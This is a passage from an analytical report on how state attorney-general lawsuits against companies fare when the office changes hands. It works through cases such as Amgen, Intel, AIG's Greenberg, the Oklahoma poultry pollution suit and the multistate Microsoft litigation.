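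On 5 October 2026 the federal court ruled for Virginia. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jones Secures Major Legal Victory Upholding Virginia’s In-State Tuition Law* quotes the court on the "virtual certainty of appeal", so the outcome is not settled. Jones's decision mattered more than most of those Miyares made in 2022 because Virginia was the defendant. If its attorney general had kept agreeing with the Justice Department, nobody would have defended the statute on the state's behalf.

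Jones made other reversals in his first month. According to the Virginia Attorney General's *30 Days of Action*, he paused an appeal that stood in the way of the state's return to a regional programme to cut greenhouse gases. He also withdrew a legal opinion on gun rights that Miyares had issued in his final hours in office. The document lists $17.85 million in price-fixing settlements with two drug makers and no dropped suits against companies. That fits the office view, although an AG would be unlikely to advertise dropping such a suit.

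### Company cases in Louisiana, Ohio and California

Foti's suit against the drug maker Amgen was very easy to abandon, because he filed it on 14 January 2008, the day Caldwell took the oath. Foti had finished third in the October 2007 primary, behind Caldwell. The suit accused Amgen of penalising cancer clinics that did not buy enough Aranesp, its drug for anaemia caused by chemotherapy.

Foti had hired private lawyers from two firms to run the case, in a letter dated three days before he left office. One firm and a lawyer at the other had each given $5,000 to his failed campaign, according to Insurance Journal's *La. AG Drops Predecessor’s Case Against Biotech Company* (2008).

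Caldwell's office dismissed Louisiana's antitrust suit against Amgen without prejudice in April. Allen Usry, a private lawyer who represented the office, told Legal Newsline that the withdrawal was not a comment on the merits (*Louisiana AG drops Amgen anti-trust lawsuit*). Caldwell was watching similar litigation in New Jersey before deciding whether to refile. Amgen's lawyers had called the Louisiana suit a "mirror image" of the New Jersey cases. It is unclear whether Louisiana refiled.

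The Amgen suit is a poor test of whether company cases survive a handover, because Caldwell may have thought it duplicated other litigation or disliked paying lawyers whom a defeated rival had picked from the rival's own donors. He told the Associated Press that he had inherited some "curious" cases. The same lawyers were also suing large insurers for the state over Hurricane Katrina claims, and when Caldwell dropped the Amgen case, his office had not said what it would do with that one. The Amgen suit does show that a last-minute filing gives a case little protection. It had no trial date or favourable ruling that would have made it harder to drop, and Caldwell ended it with a notice to the court.

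Cordray dropped Ohio's lead-paint suit almost two years after Dann filed it. Dann had sued ten companies in April 2007, with the paint maker Sherwin-Williams as the lead defendant. He filed partly to preserve the state's right to sue while the Republican legislature and the Democratic governor fought over a bill that limited such claims, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). He asked the court to put the case on hold when he filed it. That August the state's supreme court upheld the bill, and Ohio cities' lead-paint suits eventually collapsed, as Cleveland Scene recounts.

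Ohio Attorney General Marc Dann resigned over a sex scandal in May 2008, and his interim successor left the state's lead paint lawsuit pending. Richard Cordray won the election for the rest of the term, took office in January 2009 and announced on 6 February that he was dismissing it. He cited "the law, facts, and adverse legal rulings in these types of cases nationally", according to Bartlit Beck (2009), a law firm that had helped win some of those rulings for the industry. He also said he strongly agreed that lead paint was a real problem, Legal Newsline reported in *Cordray dismisses lead paint lawsuit*.

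The dismissal ended government lead-paint litigation in Ohio because the state's case was the only one left, according to the Federalist Society's *The Rise and Fall of Lead Paint Litigation in Ohio* (2009). Business groups praised the decision. Cordray's explanation is credible because many similar cases had failed, but Dann, whose name was on the complaint, might have continued the case.

Brown defended California's suit against six carmakers for most of his time as AG, though it is often remembered as one that a successor dropped. Lockyer had filed it in September 2006 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and the North American units of Toyota, Honda and Nissan. He argued that greenhouse gases from their vehicles were a public nuisance (a harm to rights the whole public shares) and that the state deserved damages for injuries such as the shrinking Sierra Nevada snowpack.

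Brown apparently had doubts about the suit before his election. He tried to settle with the carmakers, failed, and continued the case. In September 2007 a federal judge dismissed it because it raised political questions for Congress and the president to resolve. Brown appealed. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. General Motors Corp* dates his withdrawal of the appeal to 19 June 2009, and the court granted it five days later, leaving the dismissal in place.

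Brown said that new federal fuel-economy standards and the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health had made the suit unnecessary. "With the new Administration in Washington, the rules have radically changed," he said in a statement quoted in Rizo's *Brown drops greenhouse lawsuit against automakers*. He also cited what Howard's *Calif. Drops Appeal Of Auto Emissions Suit* (2009) calls the "grievous condition" of the American car industry.

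Brown dropped the case after the state had lost at trial level and the president had changed. By then he had kept it going far longer than Lockyer, who left office less than four months after filing it. Lockyer might well have dropped it at that point too, so the case is weak evidence for the officer view. More generally, a count of inherited suits that successors dropped would overstate the effect of handovers, because AGs also give up their own cases when the law or the facts turn against them.

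### Mississippi's suit against Google

In a suit under SB 53, one state would sue a large technology company under the state's own statute. The closest of these examples is Mississippi's case against Google, during which the attorney general's office also changed parties.

Hood sued Google in January 2017 over its free software for schools. *Mississippi Attorney General Sues Google Over Student-Data Privacy* (Herold, 2017) describes the main allegation as being that Google had publicly promised not to use student data for commercial purposes such as targeted advertising, but its policies on tracking students online remained unclear. Hood relied on Mississippi's consumer protection law and wanted a judge to stop the practice. The possible fine under the suit was $10,000 per student account, and about half of the state's school districts used the service. In August 2018 the state's supreme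 court voted 6–2 to let the case stay in the county where Hood had filed it (Insurance Journal, 2018).

Hood ran for governor in 2019, Fitch took over in January 2020, and no readily available news report or court decision shows how Mississippi's suit against Google ended. Fitch may have dropped it, settled it quietly or left it dormant. According to the law firm Hunton, a federal court dismissed New Mexico's similar suit against Google in September 2020, holding that the state had not stated a valid claim under the federal law on children's online privacy. That ruling may have given Fitch a legal reason to lose interest, though it would not have decided the Mississippi suit, which rested on state consumer law.

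Fitch's record elsewhere gives some reason to doubt that she rejected such cases on principle. Hood had dozens of suits pending that he had filed with the help of private lawyers, and whether his successor would keep hiring them was a key issue in the race to replace him, according to the Northside Sun. Fitch continued the practice in at least one matter involving a large company, the health insurer Centene, which ended in a settlement. Our Tupelo remarked that people who used to attack Hood for the practice said nothing about Fitch's use of it. Nobody seems to have published what became of the dozens of suits she inherited.

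### Why government cases are easier to leave

Nessel and Miyares could leave most of their government cases and lose almost nothing, because other plaintiffs kept the suits going. Leaving also won them approval from their own voters. But in the three company suits, the state was the only plaintiff, so its exit ended the case. A successor who drops such a suit gives up any money the state might have recovered and has to explain why the company should pay nothing.

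Nessel and Miyares explained their decisions by saying that they disagreed with the positions their states had taken. Caldwell pointed to parallel litigation, Cordray to losses in other courts and Brown to new federal policy. None of these three said that the state should not sue such companies. Stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, though, because an AG who dropped a case to please a donor would also give a legal reason.

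These three company suits were also unusually easy to justify dropping. One had been filed hours before the handover, another had lost much of its legal basis, and a judge had already thrown out the third. They are little guide to how a successor would treat a strong case with good evidence and several years of work behind it. They also don't show what a successor from the other party would do with such a case, which is the situation that most worries people who expect enforcement to end when the officer leaves. Mississippi could have been an example, but nobody reported the outcome.

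### Studies of turnover and the counting problem

These examples are anecdotal, and no published study appears to have tracked a set of inherited cases through handovers and counted how many continued. The closest research concerns elections and enforcement more broadly.

Wiedemann (2022), in *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General*, studied publicly traded companies that donated to AG candidates across 230 elections between 1990 and 2018. A simple comparison of firms with and without a connection to an AG showed no sizeable or statistically significant difference in how often AGs investigated them. But donors may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their risk of investigation, so he turned to close races.

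If a candidate wins by a point or two, luck largely decides which donors have a connection to the attorney general. Firms that backed narrow winners should then resemble firms that backed narrow losers, and a later difference between them probably comes from the connection. Wiedemann excluded firms that had given to both sides and checked whether the AG acted against each remaining firm within four years of the election. Backing the winner reduced the chance of an investigation by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on how he set up the calculation. Among firms that were convicted or settled, connected firms paid penalties two to three times lower than the others.

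These results give the officer view some support, but they are fragile. Only 33 of the elections had a margin below 5%, few firms in those races faced an investigation at all, and the drop in investigations was not statistically significant in every version of the calculation. The study also doesn't separate inherited cases from new ones, and the sitting AG won some of the close elections. Its enforcement data come from databases of public actions and antitrust cases, which would generally miss an investigation that an AG closed without announcing it. Part of the measured effect could come from inherited investigations that the winner ended, but how much can't be determined from these data.

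*Antitrust Enforcement by State Attorneys General*, published in *Business and Politics*, uses a dataset of all state antitrust actions between 1990 and 2008. It argues that the shift of antitrust enforcement from the federal government to the states tied this litigation to AGs' political incentives. This claim is also about AGs in general, and we cannot tell from a count of actions what successors did with cases already pending.

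The public databases have the same gap. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate misconduct, has compiled more than 7,000 actions by state AGs. Baggaley describes a report on 644 of these, all multistate actions, which brought in more than $100 billion in settlements over two decades. Such a list is useful for studying successful enforcement, but anyone who used settlements to study handovers would miss the suits that a successor dropped without one.

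News reports have a different bias. They overrepresent exits from government cases because AGs announce them, as Nessel did several times in three weeks. Unlike a closed investigation, a dropped company suit leaves a court record and is sometimes reported in the business pages. Suppose a new AG inherits 20 government suits, 20 company suits and 80 confidential investigations of companies. She withdraws from 8 of the government suits, drops 1 company suit and closes 40 of the investigations. Newspapers report the eight government cases and the one company case, and readers conclude that company enforcement is safe. In fact, she has abandoned 40% of the government cases and 41% of the company matters. These numbers are invented, but the public record of a typical handover would not rule them out.

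The total number of matters an AG inherits is also missing. Nessel's office announced 26 withdrawals without saying how many federal cases Michigan was involved in, so they could be most of 30 cases or a small share of 200. For company cases, a researcher could use court records in each state to list the suits pending on the day of the handover and follow each one to its end. The researcher would also need to look at similar offices where the AG stayed, since some suits fail and some investigations find nothing whoever is in charge. For investigations, only the offices themselves could supply the numbers, and they could do so without naming any companies.

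## What inherited cases yielded when they were carried on

Some successors kept the corporate lawsuits they inherited but settled them for very little. In 2017 New York's attorney general accepted $9.9 million in a case where the state had once demanded about $6 billion. But most of the state's claims had fallen away by then, and the attorney general who filed the suit might not have gotten more either.

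### Four tests of a cheap settlement

The most common way to judge a settlement, comparing it with the sum the state demanded, is also the least reliable. The AG who files the suit chooses that sum, sometimes with headlines in mind, and newspapers judge a successor against it years later.

A fairer comparison is usually with what others with similar claims obtained from the same defendant. That can still mislead if they suffered a different harm or settled at a better time. Court rulings before the settlement matter too, because a claim is worth less in settlement after a judge throws out most of it, whoever is attorney general. Continuing a case also means paying lawyers and experts, waiting years and risking a loss.

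A rough formula combines the rulings with the cost. If the state has a probability *p* of winning a sum *J*, and finishing the case would cost *C*, then going on is worth

*pJ* − *C*,

and a settlement is cheap if it falls well below that. Suppose the state demands $40 million from the hypothetical camera firm, has a 30% chance of winning all of it and would spend another $2 million on the case. Going on is worth $10 million, so a $10 million settlement is fair although it is only a quarter of the demand. If a judge then strikes out three quarters of the damages, going on is worth just $1 million. A successor who gets $3 million at that point has done well, and will still read that the state settled for less than a tenth of what it wanted.

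Outsiders can work out what chance of winning would justify a settlement and ask whether that chance is believable, though they don't know what the state thought its chances were.

| Case | AG who sued | AG who settled | Amount | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia v. Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen | Darrell McGraw (D), 2012 | Patrick Morrisey's office (R), 2017 | $36 million | $37 million from McKesson in 2019; $400 million from all three companies for local governments in 2022 |
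| New York v. Intel | Andrew Cuomo (D), 2009 | Eric Schneiderman (D), 2012 | $6.5 million | No close one |
| New York v. Ernst & Young | Andrew Cuomo (D), 2010 | Eric Schneiderman (D), 2015 | $10 million | $99 million for investors |
| New York v. Maurice Greenberg and a colleague | Eliot Spitzer (D), 2005 | Eric Schneiderman (D), 2017 | $9.9 million | $115 million for investors, from several defendants |
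| Oklahoma v. poultry companies | Drew Edmondson (D), 2005 | Gentner Drummond (R), 2026; not in effect | $44 million | The stricter judgment the state had already won |
| US Virgin Islands v. JPMorgan | Denise George, 2022 | Ariel Smith, 2023 | $75 million | $290 million for victims |

### West Virginia's opioid suits

In 2012 McGraw sued the drug distributors Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen and a dozen smaller ones, as the reporter Eric Eyre recounts. The state accused them of feeding an opioid epidemic by failing to monitor and report steep increases in painkiller orders. Morrisey took over in January 2013, and the suits continued under him. In January 2017 Cardinal agreed to pay $20 million and AmerisourceBergen $16 million. By then, nine of the smaller companies had paid a total of more than $11 million, according to Eyre.

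Five years later those sums looked very low. In August 2022 Cardinal, AmerisourceBergen and a third large distributor, McKesson, agreed to pay $400 million to more than 100 of West Virginia's cities and counties, as Knauth reported in *West Virginia cities reach $400 million opioid distributor settlement* (2022). The state's settlements with the same three companies totaled $73 million. The companies are paying the $400 million over 12 years, according to Hessler and Pierson, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it appears. At a 5% discount rate, twelve equal yearly payments would have been worth about $295 million in 2022, still four times what the state received. The local total excludes Huntington and Cabell County, which were not part of the deal.

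West Virginia had done reasonably well by the standards of the time. McKesson paid the state $37 million in 2019, the largest settlement any distributor had reached with a state in the opioid litigation, according to Claims Journal's *McKesson to Pay $37 Million to Resolve West Virginia Opioid Lawsuit* (2019). Comparing that settlement with those of 2022 judges Morrisey's office against amounts that no state had yet obtained from a distributor.

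Court rulings do not explain why the settlement was so small. Before the 2017 settlement, a state judge ruled that the companies could keep their pill shipment totals sealed if they settled within two weeks, the West Virginia Record reported. That put pressure on the companies, not the state. The federal drug agency's records show why the companies might have wanted the totals kept secret. Cardinal alone shipped 241 million opioid pills to West Virginia between 2007 and 2012, so its $20 million settlement came to about eight cents a pill.

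In early 2017 the state's suit against McKesson was stuck in federal court with no settlement in sight. Two years later it produced almost twice what Cardinal had paid, although Eyre ranks McKesson only second among the companies shipping prescription opioids to the state. Judging by that result, the state would probably have received more from Cardinal if it had waited to settle.

Morrisey's office filed the McKesson suit itself in 2016, so the difference might mean that an AG pushes harder in his own cases than in inherited ones. It might also mean that opioid claims were becoming more valuable everywhere. The second explanation seems more likely, because the local governments, whose suits did not depend on the AG, also did far better in 2022 than the state had in 2017. In spring 2022, Morrisey's office obtained $161.5 million from the drug makers Teva and Allergan a month after their trial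 began, according to JURIST's *Drug manufacturers reach $161.5M settlement with West Virginia AG over opioid epidemic* (2022).

The Cardinal settlement also involved a conflict of interest. Morrisey's wife lobbied for the company in Washington until 2016, and he recused himself from the suit in 2013, as Jim Letizia reported. His recusal didn't remove the conflict entirely, because the lawyers who ran the case still worked for him. But two departments of Governor Earl Ray Tomblin's administration had joined the suit as plaintiffs, according to West Virginia Executive. Tomblin, a Democrat, announced the settlement jointly with the AG's office, so a Republican AG's connection to Cardinal cannot fully explain its amount.

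Morrisey's office has defended its record by citing the size of its settlements. It said the McKesson settlement was believed to be the largest of its kind between a state and a single distributor, and that it brought the total from 13 companies to more than $84 million. The West Virginia Record's *Governor, AG's office announce $37 million settlement with McKesson* reported both claims, but neither resolves the question about Cardinal in particular.

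### Intel: a claim that the court had already cut down

New York's cases show a change of attorney general without a change of party, because Spitzer, Cuomo and Schneiderman, who held the office in turn, were all Democrats. In November 2009 Cuomo sued the chipmaker Intel in federal court in Delaware, accusing it of threatening computer makers and paying them billions of dollars in kickbacks to preserve its monopoly. Schneiderman took over in January 2011 and settled the case thirteen months later for $6.5 million, which Engadget's *Intel settles antitrust lawsuit with New York attorney general, pays hardly anything* (2012) treated as a trivial sum.

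Two months earlier, Judge Leonard Stark had granted all three of Intel's motions to narrow the case. According to May (2012), in *Intel Agrees to Settle New York Attorney General's Antitrust Action*, New York could no longer claim triple damages under state law for its consumers, or sue on behalf of cities and other local public bodies that had bought computers with Intel chips. Stark also ruled that much of the claim was too old. The state had alleged misconduct going back to about 1999, but its remaining claims covered only three years.

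According to the settlement agreement, as published by NAAG (2020), the AGs' national association, the rulings had "effectively eviscerated the State's damages claims". Plaintiffs rarely sign such a statement, but both sides had a reason to include it. Intel wanted to show that it had won, and Schneiderman could use it to explain the settlement amount. Even so, the rulings did reduce *J* in the formula to a small fraction of what Cuomo had sought. The Federal Trade Commission had filed its own complaint against Intel in December 2009, but that was an administrative case, so it offers no damages figure for comparison.

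Before settling, Schneiderman's office proposed to dismiss the federal case so that it could start again in state court, according to International Business Times' *Intel Settles N.Y. Antitrust Case for Just $6.5M*. That would have meant more years of litigation over claims that Intel would again have attacked. Under the eventual agreement, New York instead dismissed the case with prejudice, ended its investigations of the same conduct and promised its best efforts to return or destroy the documents it had obtained from Intel. A later AG could not revive the claims and would no longer have most of the evidence.

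Intel pointed out that it had admitted nothing and did not have to change how it did business. The money covered only part of the state's legal costs. The outcome was poor for New York, but Cuomo probably would not have obtained much more in February 2012, because Judge Stark had narrowed his case.

### Greenberg: investors settled first

In 2005, Spitzer sued Maurice Greenberg, the former chief executive of the insurer American International Group (AIG). He accused Greenberg and AIG's former finance chief of using two sham reinsurance deals to make AIG look healthier than it was. The suit rested mainly on the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud statute. AIG was also an original defendant and paid $1.6 billion in 2006 to settle with regulators. Greenberg refused to settle, and the case passed to Cuomo in 2007 and Schneiderman in 2011.

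What happened next had little to do with either handover. In 2008 New York's highest court ruled, in a case about credit cards, that the AG could not win restitution for victims who had already settled a federal class action, even if the settlement had not covered their losses. As Carrier Management (2013) explained, this created a race between the AG and private lawyers, because the AG could no longer recover those victims' losses if the private lawyers settled first.

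AIG investors settled with several defendants, including Greenberg, before the state's suit against him was resolved. A federal judge approved the $115 million settlement on 10 April 2013. Schneiderman's office had tried to block it, and its lawyer David Ellenhorn had warned that Greenberg would use it to escape the much larger liability he could face in the state's suit. The office dropped its damages claim fifteen days after the approval.

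The state's solicitor general, Barbara Underwood, wrote in a letter that New York was withdrawing the claim "to avoid further delay and expedite the trial" (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2013). But the state's highest court, in *People v. Greenberg* (vLex), said the AG had withdrawn it as a result of the investors' settlement.

In 2013 Judge Smith, writing for the same court in *People of the State of New York v. Greenberg*, held that the state had enough evidence to take the rest of the case to trial. In 2016 the court ruled that the attorney general could seek repayment of the defendants' gains and a permanent ban on their serving as company officers, according to Justia's *People v Greenberg* (2016). The trial began that September, and both defendants testified.

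Before the case settled in February 2017, the state was seeking $50 million and a ban, according to Skadden's *Former AIG Chairman Settles Case With New York Attorney General* (2017). Skadden was one of Greenberg's law firms and had a strong incentive to emphasize how far the claim had shrunk. Under the settlement, Greenberg paid $9 million and his colleague paid $900,000, with no ban. The $9.9 million total was less than 0.2% of the original demand of up to $6 billion and about 20% of what the state could still seek at trial.

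The 20% settlement looks low for a case that had survived so many challenges, but it was final and included an acknowledgement by Greenberg that he had initiated, taken part in and approved the two transactions. Finality mattered because Greenberg was 91, he and his colleague had brought eight appeals before the trial started, and a state victory would certainly have led to more. If money had been all that mattered and finishing the case had cost little, the state should have accepted 20% only if it put its chance of winning at around one in five.

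Schneiderman treated that acknowledgement as an admission of fraud. Greenberg's lawyer, David Boies, called that account "false and misleading" and said the agreed statement did not mention fraudulent accounting (Insurance Journal, *Greenberg, New York AG Settle Long-Running Reinsurance Dispute*, 2017).

According to Insurance Observer, Greenberg had also paid $15 million in 2009 to settle with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying the allegations. His colleague's settlement with the SEC (2009) included a three-year ban from running public companies. New York took less money than the SEC and got no ban, but it obtained a statement about what the two men had done. The New York Attorney General (2017) added that the two payments together would cost Greenberg nearly all his bonuses from the period. That result is reasonable as repayment but disappointing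 if the aim was to keep him out of the industry.

### Ernst & Young: a low price after a victory

Cuomo sued the accounting firm Ernst & Young on 21 December 2010, eleven days before he handed over to Schneiderman. He accused the firm of approving an accounting practice at its audit client Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in 2008 helped set off the global financial crisis. Just before the end of a quarter, Lehman regularly lent out securities for cash and booked the transactions as sales. It used the cash to pay down debt, so its published accounts showed less borrowing, and took the securities back a few days later. This temporarily removed as much as $50 billion from its balance sheet.

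Cuomo sought the return of at least $150 million in fees from Ernst & Young, along with damages for investors, as Barr reported in *Cuomo sues Ernst & Young* (2010). Accounting Today's *Ernst & Young Will Pay $10 Million to End N.Y. Lehman Suit* puts the fees at up to $125 million. Schneiderman settled in April 2015 for $10 million, or 7% to 8% of the fees.

The state won the most important ruling in this case. The trial judge had dismissed the claim for the fees because neither investors nor the state had paid them, but in February 2014 the Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously restored it. *People v Ernst & Young LLP* (2014) held that the state could try to take away the profits of fraud without showing that anyone had lost money. The judges thought this power especially important where a class action might have deprived the AG of other remedies. That July the court refused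 Ernst & Young permission to appeal, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2014), a business lobby that had supported the firm.

Schneiderman settled for a small fraction of a claim that his office had just won back. If finishing the case would have cost $2 million, settling made financial sense only if he thought the state had about an 8% to 10% chance of recovering the full fees. That is very low for a claim with a favourable appeal ruling.

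The estimate may still have been sensible. The appeals court had decided only that the claim could proceed, and New York would have had to prove that the auditor took part in a fraud. Fortune's *Ernst & Young settles with N.Y. for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015) reported that an arbitration panel in a separate malpractice dispute had found any wrongdoing "overwhelmingly attributable to Lehman". New York had never before brought a Martin Act case against the auditor of a public company, and after Greenberg nobody in the office could have expected a quick trial.

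Investors recovered $99 million in a class action over the same accounts, far more than the state's $10 million settlement. According to the New York Attorney General (2015), the class action relied partly on facts that the state's investigation had uncovered, and most of the state's settlement would also go to investors. If the investigation did help the class action, the state's suit was worth more to the public than the $10 million it recovered. The office also kept a useful precedent on recovering fees.

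Even so, a lack of interest in a predecessor's case could explain this settlement more easily than the other two in New York. Cuomo had made headlines with the case in his last two weeks in office and left Schneiderman to prove it. But it is equally possible that the suit was ambitious and unlikely to succeed, and that Cuomo would have settled it for a similar sum himself.

### Oklahoma: settling for less than the judgment

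Oklahoma's suit against the poultry industry has outlasted every attorney general since 2005. Poultry waste is a good fertiliser, but its phosphorus runs off fields into the Illinois River and feeds algae. Attorney General Edmondson sued 14 companies, the largest of them Tyson Foods, to stop the pollution. "I was asking no money", he told Pope in *Oklahoma's decades-long lawsuit over pollution in Illinois River Watershed faces hurdles*. If so, there is no original monetary demand to compare a settlement with.

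The trial began about five years after Edmondson sued. He left office in January 2011, and Republicans have held the post since. Judge Gregory Frizzell did not rule until January 2023, and none of the Republican attorneys general dropped the suit while it was pending. This is only modest evidence of commitment, because an office spends little while it waits for a judge to decide.

Frizzell found the companies responsible for polluting the river and told both sides to agree on a clean-up. They had not agreed after nearly three years, so he imposed his own plan in December 2025. The order limits how much waste farmers can spread on soil that already contains a lot of phosphorus, requires the companies to fund the clean-up and pay penalties, and provides for 30 years of oversight. It does not cap the companies' costs.

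Drummond, the AG since January 2023, then tried to replace this judgment with a smaller settlement. In early 2026 he agreed to settlements worth just over $30 million with Tyson, Cargill and two other companies. KJRH's *Poultry producer to Drummond* lists the judge's objections. The agreements contained no penalties and would have expired after seven or ten years. Up to half the money could have gone to the state's outside lawyers, which would have left about $15 million for the river. The state conceded that the total waste spread on the land could rise if the industry grew.

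Frizzell rejected the agreements in April. He noted that the companies could have settled at any time before the judgment, as KGOU's *Federal judge denies settlements in Oklahoma's decades-long poultry pollution lawsuit* (2026) reported. The state appealed, so Drummond and the defendants were now both trying to undo a judgment that his own office had won. He appealed because he believed the agreements were in the state's best interests, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma files appeal of settlement rejection in poultry pollution lawsuit* (2026).

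In July he reached a new settlement of nearly $44 million with six companies. In a joint motion (State of Oklahoma, 2026), he and the companies told the appeals court that, after two trials and with twelve appeals pending, the deal would bring immediate relief to the river and end the uncertainty. The appeals court sent the matter back to Frizzell, who refused again on 18 November 2026, citing vague oversight of the money, no limit on the total waste and too short a term. The December order still stands while the appeals continue, according to KGOU's *Federal judge stands by ruling in Oklahoma poultry pollution lawsuit* (2026).

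The city of Tulsa settled a similar suit over a different watershed for $7.5 million, according to NonDoc, far less than the $44 million in this settlement. The judgment is a more important comparison, because Oklahoma had already won. The settlement is a good bargain only if the companies have a substantial chance of overturning the order on appeal, or if the state highly values finishing quickly. Both are possible after 21 years. The companies could delay the court-ordered clean-up with repeated appeals, which would reduce its benefit to the river.

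Drummond also gave a reason unrelated to the strength of the case, saying the July deal would protect natural resources while supporting "one of Oklahoma's most important industries", as quoted in KGOU's *Appeals court won't rule in Oklahoma's poultry pollution lawsuit for now* (2026). Elected AGs make such policy judgments openly, and a different AG could have made the opposite one. This makes Oklahoma better evidence for the officer view than any of the New York settlements. The case also shows how much protection a judgment can give, because before December 2025 Drummond could have signed a settlement on the same terms without first persuading the judge to vacate a final order.

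That protection is incomplete. If the appeals go ahead, the state's lawyers will have to defend an order that their own AG has repeatedly asked the courts to cancel, and the companies' lawyers will no doubt quote his reasons.

### The Virgin Islands: the AG lost her job and the suit went on

Denise George, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, had already obtained $105 million from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who had abused women and girls in the territory. In late December 2022 she sued JPMorgan, his former bank, accusing it of continuing to serve him after his 2008 conviction for sex crimes and of failing to report suspicious activity. Governor Albert Bryan dismissed her within days, as Coto reported in *U.S. Virgin Islands fires attorney general in Jeffrey Epstein cases* (2023).

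Bryan later blamed a lack of communication, according to the VI Consortium. George believes she lost her job because she pursued the Epstein cases so hard, as Benny-Morrison reported in *Attorney general going after Jeffrey Epstein's estate says she was fired* (2023). Both explanations could be true, since a governor may well object if his AG sues the country's largest bank without keeping him informed.

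After she was fired, George publicly urged the government to continue its suit against JPMorgan Chase, as Gilbert reported in *Fired A.G. Calls on Bryan to Continue Lawsuit Against JPMorgan Chase* (2023). Her successors continued it, and nine months after the filing JPMorgan agreed to pay $75 million. According to Fortune (2023), $30 million of that was for charities that fight trafficking and support survivors, $25 million for infrastructure and law enforcement, and $20 million for lawyers' fees.

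Epstein's victims had settled their own class action against the bank in June for $290 million, almost four times what the territory recovered. The difference is unsurprising, because the victims had suffered the abuse themselves while the territory sued over a public harm. Unlike in New York's case against Greenberg, the earlier class settlement did not stop the territory from recovering a large sum afterwards.

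The territory also avoided the expense of a long case, but an office that settles in nine months may have accepted less than it could have won at trial. Ariel Smith, the AG who signed the settlement, called the result "an historic victory". Nobody can say what George would have obtained, but the suit clearly still had value after her dismissal.

Publicity probably helped the suit continue. The government had just dismissed the attorney general who sued Epstein's bank, and dropping the suit next would have been very awkward. Few cases against companies get that kind of attention.

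### Why inherited cases look weaker than they are

Strong cases tend to settle early. AIG paid $1.6 billion to settle with the AG who sued it, while Greenberg kept fighting under the next two. A successor therefore inherits a disproportionate share of stubborn defendants and difficult claims.

Comparing a successor's results on inherited cases with the predecessor's results would be biased in any office where strong cases finish sooner, because the successor inherits the weaker ones. In a made-up example, an attorney general files ten suits two years before leaving. The six strong ones settle before the handover for half the sum demanded, and the four weak ones pass to the successor, who gets a tenth. The successor's results look five times worse, even if any attorney general would have obtained the same.

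Outgoing AGs can make the difference look even larger. An AG who sues in the last days of a term gets publicity for a big demand but leaves the work of proving it to a successor. This may partly explain what happened with Ernst & Young and with Charles Foti's last-day suit in Louisiana, which his successor dropped without any payment.

The New York cases also show that much the same lawyers can stay on a case after a handover. Ellenhorn argued against the Greenberg class settlement in 2013, took the case to trial in 2016, and also worked on the Ernst & Young case. Assistant attorneys general Armen Morian and Tanya Trakht worked on both cases. If Schneiderman undervalued his predecessors' suits, he did so with advice from lawyers who had spent years on them. The two cases fit well with James Tierney's claim that permanent staff carry the work from one AG to the next.

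A better test would compare an AG's settlements in inherited suits with those in suits the AG filed, for claims of similar strength and age. West Virginia comes closest, with inherited suits against Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen and the AG's own suit against McKesson, but opioid claims were rising in value, which makes the comparison unreliable. If ten-year-old suits settled for just as little in offices where the AG never changed, delay would be a better explanation than turnover.

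An attorney general's preferences may take years to affect an inherited case. In Oklahoma, Drummond had been in office for about three years when he first agreed to trade the judgment away. A company facing an inherited suit may learn less from the successor's first months than from what the successor does once the state has something valuable to give up.

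## Whether a coalition of states keeps a case alive

In most of the inherited suits against companies described so far, the state was suing alone, so one new attorney general could end the case. In a multistate coalition, the other states can carry on. The coalitions that sued Microsoft and the concert company Live Nation both continued through changes of party in several AG offices, and both kept litigating after the federal government settled early. But the states that carried on against Microsoft gained little by it, and the states suing Live Nation don't yet know what they have won.

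### How the work is divided

NAAG's *About Multistate Enforcement Actions and Settlements* defines a multistate action as one in which two or more AGs coordinate their investigation and legal action against the same defendant. Lawyers from a small lead group usually read the documents, hire the experts and negotiate with the company, while the other members contribute some staff or money, or little more than a signature. In a $188.6 million surgical mesh settlement in 2021, for example, California and Washington led and 46 other AGs took part.

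Each AG in a coalition still decides for their own state. In 2021 the three largest opioid distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion in a settlement with 54 AGs, but Alabama and West Virginia stayed out and resolved their claims separately. In consumer cases, coalition members often file in their own state courts, as they did over surgical mesh. Antitrust coalitions more often share one complaint in federal court.

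When an ordinary member leaves a coalition, the other states are hardly affected. A lead state is harder to replace, because its lawyers know the witnesses and documents and it may be paying a large share of the experts' fees. Suppose ten states sue the camera firm together. The case will cost $6 million however many states take part, and each state expects to recover $1 million. With all ten, each pays $600,000 and the suit is worthwhile. If four leave, the other six pay $1 million each and only break even. If a fifth leaves, the remaining five would pay $1.2 million each and should stop or settle. Early exits can therefore cause later ones, even among AGs who still believe in the case.

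A state that leaves a coalition gives up its share of any damages, but its residents may still benefit if the other states win. A firm that has to stop uploading camera footage in nine states will probably stop in the tenth too, because selling two versions of the camera is awkward. This reduces the effect of a successor who opposes the case, but it also tempts AGs to let other states do the work. A coalition also needs overlapping laws, and the states' new AI statutes may not overlap.

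### Microsoft, 1998 to 2004

In May 1998, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft alongside the US Justice Department, accusing it of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. Himes (2001), a lawyer in the New York AG's office, told the Senate that New York had played a central role since the investigation. In January 1999, with the trial already under way, the AG offices of the two largest states in the coalition changed parties. The Democrats Eliot Spitzer in New York and Bill Lockyer in California succeeded Republicans, and both continued the case. Two years later, the Republican Mark Shurtleff succeeded a Democrat in Utah and also continued it.

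South Carolina had left in December 1998 without a change of attorney general. Charlie Condon, the Republican who had joined the suit, had just won re-election. He argued that America Online's plan to buy Netscape, Microsoft's main rival in web browsers, showed that the market was competitive. New Mexico settled in July 2001 under a Democrat who had inherited the case from another Democrat.

The plaintiffs won at trial, and the judge ordered Microsoft to be broken up. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the main finding against the company but threw out the break-up order. By then the presidency had changed parties too, and on 2 November 2001 the Justice Department announced a settlement that left Microsoft as one company.

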